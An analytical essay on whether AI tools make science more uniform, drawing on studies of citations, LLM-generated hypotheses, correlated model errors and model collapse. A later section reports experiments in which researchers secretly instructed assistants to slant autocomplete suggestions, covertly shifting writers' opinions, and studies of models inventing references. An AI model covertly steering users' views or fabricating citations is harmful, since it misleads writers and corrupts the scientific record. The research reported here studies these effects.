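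The other main result is a 22% fall in "engagement", which measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. Ten papers that cite the same study form 45 pairs. If nine pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%, and a 22% fall would leave about seven linked pairs. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. However, papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground on average than those that cite a non-AI paper, so they don't seem to be confined to the AI paper's narrow subject.

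AI tools can also draw scientists towards neglected topics. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave researchers predicted structures for proteins whose shapes nobody had worked out in the laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Early drug development has not shown a similar increase so far. Because AlphaFold supplied missing data, the growth in basic research fits the view that scarce data, more than AI itself, keeps researchers away from a topic.

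AI papers can also be unusual individually but similar to each other. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth for new combinations of existing knowledge. The first paper to apply a neural network to coral reefs makes an unusual combination, but a thousand papers that each apply a neural network to a new subject will have a lot in common.

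None of this tests LLM-assisted writing. The detector looks for AI in the title or abstract, so a biologist who has ChatGPT write the whole Discussion section counts as a non-user unless the abstract mentions it. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right that 77% of biomedical papers had LLM help in 2025, most of the LLM-assisted papers from that year are in the comparison group. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with papers published since 2023, but they used the same detector and call the result preliminary.

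### Asking models for hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested LLMs' ideas directly. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in social science and chemistry. An OpenAI model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 models from eight companies only the puzzle and background and asked them for hypotheses.

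They sent the papers' authors five of these hypotheses each, chosen to be as different as possible. Usable ratings came back from 6,749 scientists, about one for every 18 papers. They returned 25,139 sets, scoring each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt it. The scientists who answered resembled those who didn't in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI, but could still have differed in their opinion of AI.

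The study measured variety using embeddings of the hypotheses, not the scientists' ratings. Models that answer immediately proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, differed more from one another and covered a wider range. The comparison between reasoning models and human scientists was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show that scientists who use reasoning models will have a narrower range of ideas than those who work alone. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the narrowest results came from the models that answer immediately, which scientists don't have to use.

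Bao and colleagues found no evidence that two models from the same company produced more similar ideas than two from different companies. This agrees with Wenger and Kenett's results on creativity tests.

The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another or is unrelated to it. According to the study's abstract, no model proposes them spontaneously, but the detailed results show only that every model proposed them less often than people, who did so infrequently. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the published literature, because journals prefer positive findings and models learn from what journals print. Scientists who relied on these models for hypotheses would then be even less likely to test whether an accepted effect is absent.

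The human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors already knew their results. An author who found no effect could present its absence as the hypothesis, while the models had to generate theirs without any of the data. This difference may explain some of the gap. The models might also have proposed more null hypotheses if the prompt had asked for them.

The ratings suggest that scientists do some of the narrowing themselves. When deciding which ideas to adopt, they gave an idea's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Even a model that offered a wide range of suggestions would do little to broaden research if users kept choosing the safe ones. But the scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. If a specialist in malaria and a specialist in memory each choose the most familiar suggestion, they may become less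 adventurous without becoming more like each other.

### Fewer papers report finding nothing

Bao and colleagues separately analyzed nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The analysis compares time periods rather than people with and without LLMs. The share of papers with at least one null claim in the abstract had been rising, perhaps because of reforms that encourage scientists to publish negative results. It fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially in medicine. The range of topics in medicine widened and then narrowed.

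The timing of the rise in papers without null claims fits the hypothesis experiment, but part of the rise could be a change in wording. The team's classifier relies on wording, including cues such as "no effect". If an LLM changes "the drug had no effect on survival" to "survival remained comparable between groups", the classifier might miss the null result even though the finding is the same. Running the classifier on old abstracts before and after an LLM polishes them would show how often this happens.

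The contraction in medicine is also uncertain, since Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of the apparent narrowing in their own biomedical data to stock phrases. The medical finding isn't fully independent support for the *Nature* study either, because the two studies share an author and use the same AI detector and embedding model. The shared author, James Evans, is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who discloses an affiliation with Google.

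Bao and colleagues also built a simulation in which AI's suppression of null results cut a field's net knowledge from 0.76 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means no error. They assumed the suppression, so the simulation can't be evidence that AI suppresses null results.

### What LLM users read and cite

The main evidence against narrowing comes from a study that did look for LLM-assisted writing, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They estimated how much of each abstract an LLM had altered and treated an author as an adopter from the first abstract that passed a threshold. They then compared how adopters' work changed after that point with the work of authors who never passed the threshold.

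After scientists started using LLMs, they posted 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. They also became 11.9% more likely to cite books, although this result was not statistically significant on SSRN. The work they cited was about four and a half months newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact. These effects are small, but they are evidence against the fear that LLMs direct everyone to the same classics.

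The detector is a weak point. Kusumegi and colleagues used Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method, with GPT-3.5 as the source of LLM text. The method works well on large collections, but a single abstract contains few words. The threshold for flagging an abstract was an estimated 10% of sentences altered by an LLM, which is less than one sentence in an abstract of eight. The scores correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, but at only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another academic method.

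The detector also can't identify which co-author used the LLM, so it counts all of them as adopters, and it misses anyone who used one only outside the abstract. These errors mix users with non-users, which would usually make a real effect look smaller. Self-selection could make it look larger, because an ambitious new project might lead someone to take up an LLM, write more and read more widely at the same time.

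A second test, which does not rely on the detector, uses Microsoft's addition of a GPT-4-based chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared what people opened on arXiv when they came from Bing or from Google, before and after the launch. After the launch, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate relative to Google users, and the works they opened were about two months newer and less cited. Many Bing users would still have been using ordinary search, which dilutes the measured effect of the chatbot. This is good evidence that AI search can change what scientists find, but the test did not examine AI help with writing.

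Two other studies also found changes in reference lists. Feng and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers cite more references and a wider variety of them, but warn that some may be only loosely connected to the argument. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the number of references per paper has been growing faster in the health and life sciences, and suggest that researchers there have begun using LLMs to review the literature.

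### Broader scientists, narrower science

Even if each scientist reads more widely, scientists may not differ more from one another. Suppose three laboratories study sleep, one in mice, one in bats and one in fish. If an AI assistant leads each of them to study all three animals, each laboratory will cover more animals, but all three will cover the same ones. To find out whether this is happening, researchers have to compare different scientists' questions or reference lists. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the age, type and popularity of what people cited, not how much their lists overlapped, so the results would look just as good if all AI adopters had moved to the same new books.

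Zheng and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that the average scientist published in 2.8 fields in 2025, up from 2.3 in 2022 and about 16% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Papers in major fields also became more evenly spread across more than 3,000 topics, so scientists were not simply broadening into the same few areas.

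This is the best sign so far that topics have not narrowed, at least in biomedicine, but LLMs may not be the reason. Covid-19 drew many biomedical researchers to one subject from 2020, and their return to other work would also spread papers more evenly across topics.

Self-selection is clear in these data. Zheng and colleagues compared 244,062 scientists whose recent papers showed strong signs of LLM writing with 211,911 whose papers showed almost none, matching them on career stage, field, type of country and output. The heavy users had already worked in more fields before ChatGPT existed, and the gap widened after 2022, a pattern the researchers call "selection-plus-reinforcement". Comparing the two groups only in 2025 would therefore overstate the effect of LLMs, because the difference largely existed already.

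Changes in who publishes can shift the literature's topics even if no scientist changes direction. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that output rose by 43% to 89% among AI adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, but by only 24% to 46% among those with European names in English-speaking countries. As a hypothetical example, two countries each publish 100 papers a year, with 30 on cancer in the first and 60 in the second. If output grows by 25% in the first and 90% in the second, cancer's share of all papers rises from 45% to 48%, even though neither country has changed its mix of topics. This increase would look like a move towards a fashionable topic. If the second country worked on neglected diseases instead, the same growth would make the literature more varied.

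### Isolating the effect of writing tools

A randomised trial could separate the effect of AI writing help on scientists' ideas from the effects of AI literature search and suggested hypotheses. Researchers would assign some laboratories to a tool that only edits text they have already written, others to a full assistant that can also search the literature and suggest hypotheses, and a control group to neither. They would assign whole laboratories rather than individuals because co-authors share drafts. Comparing the editing group with the control group would show how writing help affects ideas, and comparing the two AI groups would show what search and suggestions add.

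The trial would have to measure which questions laboratories choose next, since the questions in the papers they are revising are already settled. Experts could plainly summarize each new proposal's question, method and assumptions, so that a shared prose style didn't make the ideas look alike, and then judge how much the proposals within each group overlapped. If half the laboratories in each AI group used the same model and the rest used several, the trial could also test whether sharing a model matters. It would have to run for years, because many papers published in 2025 report projects that scientists planned before they had ever used an LLM.

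## What would a more uniform science lose, and could the loss grow?

A trial could show whether AI narrows scientists' questions, but not whether the narrowing does harm. A community that agrees on the best method may be right. Long before ChatGPT, philosophers of science studied why such a community might still do better with some dissenters, and their arguments apply regardless of who owns the AI models.

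### Dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher takes an example from the 1780s, when chemists were abandoning the theory that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that the evidence gave the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49, until an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, nobody would have worked on the new chemistry before the experiment, and nobody would have worked on the phlogiston theory once news of the result had spread. Each chemist would have behaved rationally, but Kitcher calls such a community badly run, because a theory with a 49% chance of being true deserves some attention.

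In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists' calculations seemed to show that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be right.

Kitcher worked out the best division of labour for a simpler problem, in which chemists can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* chemists using it is

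*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the highest chance the method can reach and *k* sets how quickly additional people help. The first few chemists add the most. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. That sum is highest when moving a chemist from one method to the other would gain nothing. If *N* chemists are available and method 1 is the better one, the number who should use it is

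*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and the methods' highest chances are 0.5 and 0.3. The best split puts 53 chemists on the better method and 47 on the other, which gives a 79% chance of success. If all 100 use the better method, the chance is only 50%, because 53 chemists are enough to bring that method close to its highest chance. But with only ten chemists and the same *k*, all ten should use the better method if its highest chance is more than about 2.7 times the other's.

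Ambition can lead scientists to divide themselves well between methods without anyone planning it. If the chemist who finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some chemists will leave a crowded method for a less crowded one. In the example with 100 chemists, they would stop switching when 63 were using one method and 37 the other, where the chance of success is still 79%.

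A shared AI model could upset this balance. A hundred chemists who each ask it for the more promising method could all receive the same correct answer. Some might still choose the other method, hoping to win the prize, but only if they realise how many rivals received the same advice. Many might well take the safer option, as scientists tended to when they rated ideas for Bao and colleagues.

Kitcher's calculation assumes that scientists know each method's chances and how many people are using it. Muldoon and Weisberg objected in 2011 that real scientists know far less, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025). Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson argue in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015) that Muldoon and Weisberg's own earlier model of how scientists search for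 discoveries fails to show that dividing the labour helps a community find the truth. They also argue that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best way to search. How much a community gains from variety therefore depends on the problem, and nobody has estimated *k* or *p* for a real field.

### Agreeing too soon

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, but the researchers in Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) have to learn them from experiments and from one another.

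In Zollman's example, four medical researchers are choosing between a standard treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment that seems better, so only the last two researchers test the new one.

The new treatment really is better, but both tests turn out slightly disappointing. A slightly disappointing result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and 60% if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Two disappointing results reduce the odds to 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

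Even the optimist now prefers the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and no further evidence can correct the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen just one of them, the optimist's probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and the tests would have continued.

Zollman then ran thousands of simulations with groups of different sizes. In some groups, everyone saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their own results and those of their two neighbours. The rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment, but they took much longer. Linking one member of the ring to everybody else made the ring less reliable. When Zollman compared every possible network of six people, however, failure correlated with the share of possible links that existed, not with whether one person had many more links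 than the others.

The encyclopedia gives a possible real example, which Zollman discussed in later work. Doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and blamed acid instead, until a new staining method revealed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. If the acid theory had spread more slowly, researchers might have pursued the bacterial theory long enough to find better evidence for it.

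*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) shows why Zollman's result is usually a poor reason for scientists to read less of one another's work. It repeats his simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had used options that were almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With six researchers, each making 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 53%.

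The ring's accuracy advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time. The connected group needed 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. In medicine, a gain of 0.88 percentage points would rarely justify making patients wait almost a hundred times as long.

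Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Even then, they recommend collecting more data, or having some people keep testing the option that looks worse. But they accept Zollman's more general point that a community benefits from a period of disagreement, because it holds across different models.

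An LLM that summarises every new result for every researcher would make a field more tightly connected. These simulations suggest that this would mostly speed up research in a large field with plenty of data. The danger is greater in a small field with subtle effects, such as research on a rare disease, where two or three disappointing results could persuade everyone to give up.

### Assumptions that nobody questions

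In Zollman's model, the researchers agree on what each result means. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino considers cases where that agreement is the problem. Data support a hypothesis only given certain background assumptions. For example, a correlation between exposure to a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones regulate behaviour and are not just by-products of it. Scientists often don't notice they are making such an assumption until somebody with a different point of view objects.

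Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) sets out four conditions for criticism to work. A community needs public places for criticism, beliefs that change in response to it, public standards for judging theories, and equality of intellectual authority, so that consensus doesn't come from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters. But even in an honest debate, nobody objects to an assumption that everyone shares. Longino adds that surviving the debate may strengthen such an assumption, and recommends criticism from outside the community as well as within it.

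An LLM could help with this, since a model trained on every discipline might raise an objection that nobody in the field would have thought of. But a model trained on a field's own papers will also have learned the field's assumptions, and if everyone consults the same model, they will all get much the same objections. Abdulhai and colleagues found that LLM-written peer reviews commented less on a paper's significance than human ones did, which is a small sign of this.

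Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, raise similar concerns about AI. They compare science to farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole field vulnerable to one disease. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. As a precedent, they note that when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common relative to observations of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to run online. In a "monoculture of knowers", AI replaces people with different backgrounds and training, and its built-in standpoint replaces theirs.

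Scientists may not notice either change. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI can test. They also describe an illusion of objectivity, in which researchers believe that an AI tool has no standpoint or represents every standpoint. A scientist with these illusions would see many new results and no reason to worry.

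Messeri and Crockett argue this without measuring it, though they cite studies in which teams with more varied members solved problems better or produced more highly cited papers. Citations reflect attention as well as quality. Their main examples are AI tools that propose hypotheses, stand in for human participants, analyze data or judge papers, so the argument applies less directly to an author who only wants better grammar. They think AI may pose little risk to individual scientists who use it for routine work or for tasks they could do themselves. But they warn that even competent use can spread a monoculture, because it makes AI-based research more productive than the alternatives.

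### When everyone makes the same mistake

In an interview with Scientific American, Messeri and Crockett warned that an error in a widely used AI system could have widespread effects. The size of this risk depends on how often people would otherwise have caught one another's mistakes.

Suppose three people check a claim and go with the majority, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases and exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three repeat the judgement of one model that is also wrong 20% of the time, the second and third opinions add nothing, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time.

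People who copy a model can be more accurate than people who think for themselves if the model is good enough. When three people work independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Copying the model does better only if its error rate is below 10.4%, about half that of each person. With five independent people, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, so the model's error rate would have to be below that.

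Real checkers are less independent than this, since reviewers in the same field have read the same textbooks. That makes it easier for a model to outperform them. If three reviewers make identical judgements in half of all cases and independent ones in the other half, their majority is wrong 15.2% of the time, so a model would only need an error rate below 15.2% to do better.

Even a very good model may be more useful as one opinion among several. The table assumes that a better model is wrong 10% of the time and that its mistakes are independent of people's.

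| Who checks the claim | How often the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|
| Three people, independently | 10.4% |
| Three people who all copy a model that is wrong 20% of the time | 20% |
| Three people who all copy a model that is wrong 10% of the time | 10% |
| Two people and the better model, independently | 7.2% |

Consulting several companies' models may not restore much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. If errors continue to become more correlated as accuracy improves, the remaining mistakes will be harder to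 catch by asking another model.

A test of Colombian law supports both the worry and the objection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions, so on this test a scientist would have done better to trust that model than to poll all 15. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so a model in the minority was often right when the vote was wrong.

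Sharing a tool can also do harm when people choose what to pursue. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any member's own judgment. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available. Sharing an algorithm can also worsen the choices of two laboratories that pick in turn among three leads, if only one lead is good and they can't both take the same one.

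Suppose each laboratory's own judgement ranks the good lead first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. A shared model does better, ranking it first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. If both laboratories follow the model, one takes its first choice and the other its second, so one of them gets the good lead 80% of the time.

If the laboratories rely on their own judgement, the first to choose finds the good lead half the time. When it picks a bad one, the other laboratory chooses between the remaining two. The second laboratory picks the good lead if it ranked that lead first (50%), or second behind the one already taken (12.5%). The chance that one of them finds the good lead is therefore 50% + 50% × 62.5%, or 81.25%.

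The more accurate model has made the pair slightly worse off, because the second laboratory no longer adds an independent opinion. Yet each laboratory improves its own chances by using the model, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop. The pair would benefit only if the model ranked the good lead first more than 62.5% of the time.

The loss in this example is small, and it may often be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much a hiring market can lose this way, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves other models of monoculture to future work. Neither the example nor the paper includes the possibility that a good lead could open a new field, which would make missing it a far greater loss.

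### Models that learn from assisted papers

These losses could grow if new models learn from papers that older models helped to write. Those papers would be a little more alike than earlier ones, so the new models would learn from a narrower range of text, and the papers they helped to write would be even more alike.

A simple example shows how this could happen. A bell curve, or normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ² can represent the variety in human writing, such as the length of abstracts. A very simple "model" takes *n* samples from it, calculates their mean and variance, and generates new text from a bell curve with those values. Each later model learns only from *n* samples of the previous model's output.

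The model doesn't know the true mean, so it has to measure how spread out the samples are around their own mean, *x̄*. Samples always lie closer to their own mean than to any other point, and the exact difference is

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² − *n*(*x̄* − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is *n*σ². The mean of *n* samples has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the second term averages σ². That leaves (*n* − 1)σ², and dividing by *n* gives the average variance that the model learns:

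σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)

Every round multiplies the variance by the same factor, so after *t* rounds the average is

σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 samples per round, variance falls by 1% each round. Half is gone after 69 rounds, and less than 1% remains after 500. Unusual texts disappear fastest. At first, about one text in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Once the variance has halved, only about one in 90,000 is above that same level, assuming the mean hasn't moved.

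Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. If many people ran the process separately, the average variance across their runs would then stay at σ². In almost any single run, however, the variance would still shrink towards zero, because random percentage falls and rises don't cancel out. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. A few runs with very large variances would keep the average up.

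Something similar happens to real models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on model output get worse and drift away from the real data, a process called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this collapse mainly to the gradual loss of information about the original data.

That result depends on throwing the human data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared models trained only on the latest synthetic data with models trained on all the data so far, including the original human data. The error kept growing with every round in the first case but soon levelled off in the second.

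New human data can also prevent collapse, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports from earlier research. In the bell-curve example, if ten of the 100 samples in every round come from the original human distribution, the variance settles at about 95% of its original value instead of falling to zero.

### From model collapse to knowledge collapse

A model can keep working well while its users see less and less of what people know. Peterson (2025) calls this knowledge collapse. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) quotes a definition in which people's access to the diversity of human knowledge increasingly depends on a "partial and increasingly narrow subset of views". The rest of that knowledge might still exist in libraries without anyone looking for it.

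*What and Whose Knowledge?* gives some evidence against a worsening trend. It found that the variety of models' claims about the world has generally increased over time, and that having a model retrieve documents before it answers also increased variety. A model could easily give a wider range of facts about a country while using the same metaphor about time, so this result need not conflict with the earlier finding that models' answers to creative questions have become more alike. The study also found that when models answered questions about particular countries from memory, their claims reflected English-language sources more than local ones, so more varied claims can still leave out much of what local people know.

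Using several models may help, but only up to a point. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that variety among models reduces the damage. It measures variety as the effective number of equally common items. Four ideas with equal shares count as four, but if one has 85% and the others have 5% each, they count as about 1.8. The paper also warns that even a group of models can eventually degenerate if they all learn from their collective output. Unless people add something, such a group can at best preserve what it started with.

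Scientists add measurements that no model produced, and their older papers remain available for training. Scientific publishing is therefore much closer to the simulations that keep human data than to those that discard it, so a complete collapse of the kind reported in 2024 is unlikely. Reviewers and editors may also reject some of the errors that a simulation would pass on, though they may reject unusual work too.

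New data protect some parts of a paper from uniformity better than others. In biomedicine, LLM assistance is more common in Discussion sections than in Methods sections, so a paper can report a new measurement but explain it in much the same terms a model would have used for the previous one. Also, the human samples in the bell-curve example always stay as varied as they were at the start, whereas scientists who read a lot of AI prose may start to write, and perhaps think, more like the models.

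The simulations also leave out how scientists decide what to measure. New data arrive only on questions that scientists still study, so if AI models steer them towards some questions, the evidence on others will stop growing. After Zollman's four researchers gave up on the new treatment, they could have kept publishing accurate results about the old one for the rest of their careers without discovering their mistake.

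## Can a model's owner influence what scientists write?

Papers can grow more alike without anyone intending it, but a model's owner might also push them in a particular direction. A model can favour some claims over others because of what it happened to learn in training, because its provider set a rule, or because a government or the provider's customers demanded one. An author usually can't tell from a single suggested sentence which of these shaped it. A slanted suggestion affects science only if authors accept it or it changes their minds.

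### Writing with a slanted assistant

Mor Naaman's group at Cornell University has tested how easily a model can influence what people write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which they could accept word by word.

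The software secretly told GPT-3 to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. With only one instruction at the start, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some people probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the effect was largest among those who wrote fastest. But the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The assistants shifted opinions by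 about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half as much as they shifted the writing.

The group published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some of them saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group's. About 30% of them accepted none of the suggested words, and their views shifted too. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect.

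In the other experiment, participants gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the slant of the assistant, this time GPT-4, but did not change in the control group. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

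The 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions only in the short term, so it can't show whether the shift lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use. The slant was also likely stronger than an ordinary product's would be. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% supported the intended side, because the researchers wanted to find out what someone could do with such a tool. An owner who wanted to influence writers would probably choose a milder slant that was harder to spot.

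### Would scientists be as easy to move?

The participants in these experiments were members of the public writing about policy, not scientists writing about their own results. A scientist who has spent three years on a drug trial knows whether the patients got better, and an autocomplete suggestion is unlikely to change that belief. Co-authors and reviewers could also object.

But the data settle less of a paper than this suggests. Scientists still have to decide how much space the limitations deserve, which rival explanation to take seriously and what doctors should do next. These questions are much closer to the ones in the experiments, and they belong mostly in the Discussion, the section where LLM assistance is most common. Scientists may be nearly as easy to persuade as anyone else on such questions, especially outside their own specialty.

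Strong opinions offer some protection. In the 2023 experiment, people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, and 30% of them noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it. A slanted model might therefore most influence scientists who already lean towards the view it favors, by making them more confident.

AI can also sway judgements that have nothing to do with politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their minds in about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. These people weren't experts either, and the task was ambiguous, but scientists also have to interpret ambiguous results.

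In the co-writing experiments, people also received suggestions while they were still working out what to say, whereas many scientists ask a model to correct a finished draft. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the initial idea is his.

In a direct test, scientists would write up their own data with an assistant that plays down limitations. Independent experts could then judge whether the scientists' conclusions were stronger than those of colleagues who wrote without it.

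### Which papers do models cite?

A model can be slanted without any hidden instruction. Developers train it on text that mentions famous papers far more often than obscure ones, so when a scientist asks for a reference, it is more likely to suggest a famous one. The scientist can check that the suggested paper exists and is relevant, but won't see a lesser-known paper that would have fitted better.

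Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models' choices with those of human authors in the same sentences. They removed nearly 64,000 sentences containing citations, one at a time, from 1,746 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. For each missing sentence, they gave six models the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading and the sentences on either side. Each model wrote a replacement citing the same number of papers.

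Another model classified every sentence by how it used the cited work. Supporting citations use the work as backing, contrasting citations present it as a rival or express disagreement with it, and the rest only mention it.

| Citations | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21% | 20% to 41% |
| Contrasting | 19% | 11% to 17% |
| To the authors' own work or a direct collaborator's | 7% to 10% | 0.5% to 1.6% |

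When the human sentence was critical, the models' version stayed critical in only 35% to 51% of cases and became an endorsement in 13% to 31%. Endorsements became criticism in less than 8% of cases. Giving one of the models live web search made almost no difference. The set-up may explain some of the missing criticism, because the models were given only two neighbouring sentences, without information such as a rival method's poor results in the paper's experiments. But a second model used as a judge classified even fewer citations as contrasting.

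The papers the models chose were also cited up to 4.5 times as often as those the human authors chose, with the widest gap for supporting citations. For contrasting citations, the models chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Human authors instead use their newest and least-cited references for contrasts, so relying on a model could leave recent opposing papers out of the debate.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, including structural engineering and biomedicine. Between 11% and 57% of the references didn't match any real publication. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model. These counts are high partly because the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work.

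Naser also found that when at least three models suggest the same reference, it is real about 96% of the time. Checking for such agreement is a useful way to catch made-up references, but it might worsen the bias toward famous papers, because those are presumably the ones that several models suggest.

Human citation is a biased standard of comparison. Scientists cite famous papers partly because they are famous, and Liu and colleagues found that scientists favour themselves and their collaborators most when they want support for a claim. The models didn't show this bias, but they had little opportunity to, because their instructions didn't include the authors' names. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals, but showed less bias than human authors by gender, ethnicity and country. In that research,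 models also favoured newer papers, whereas Liu and colleagues found a preference for older ones, so the preference for famous work is better established than any preference for newer or older work.

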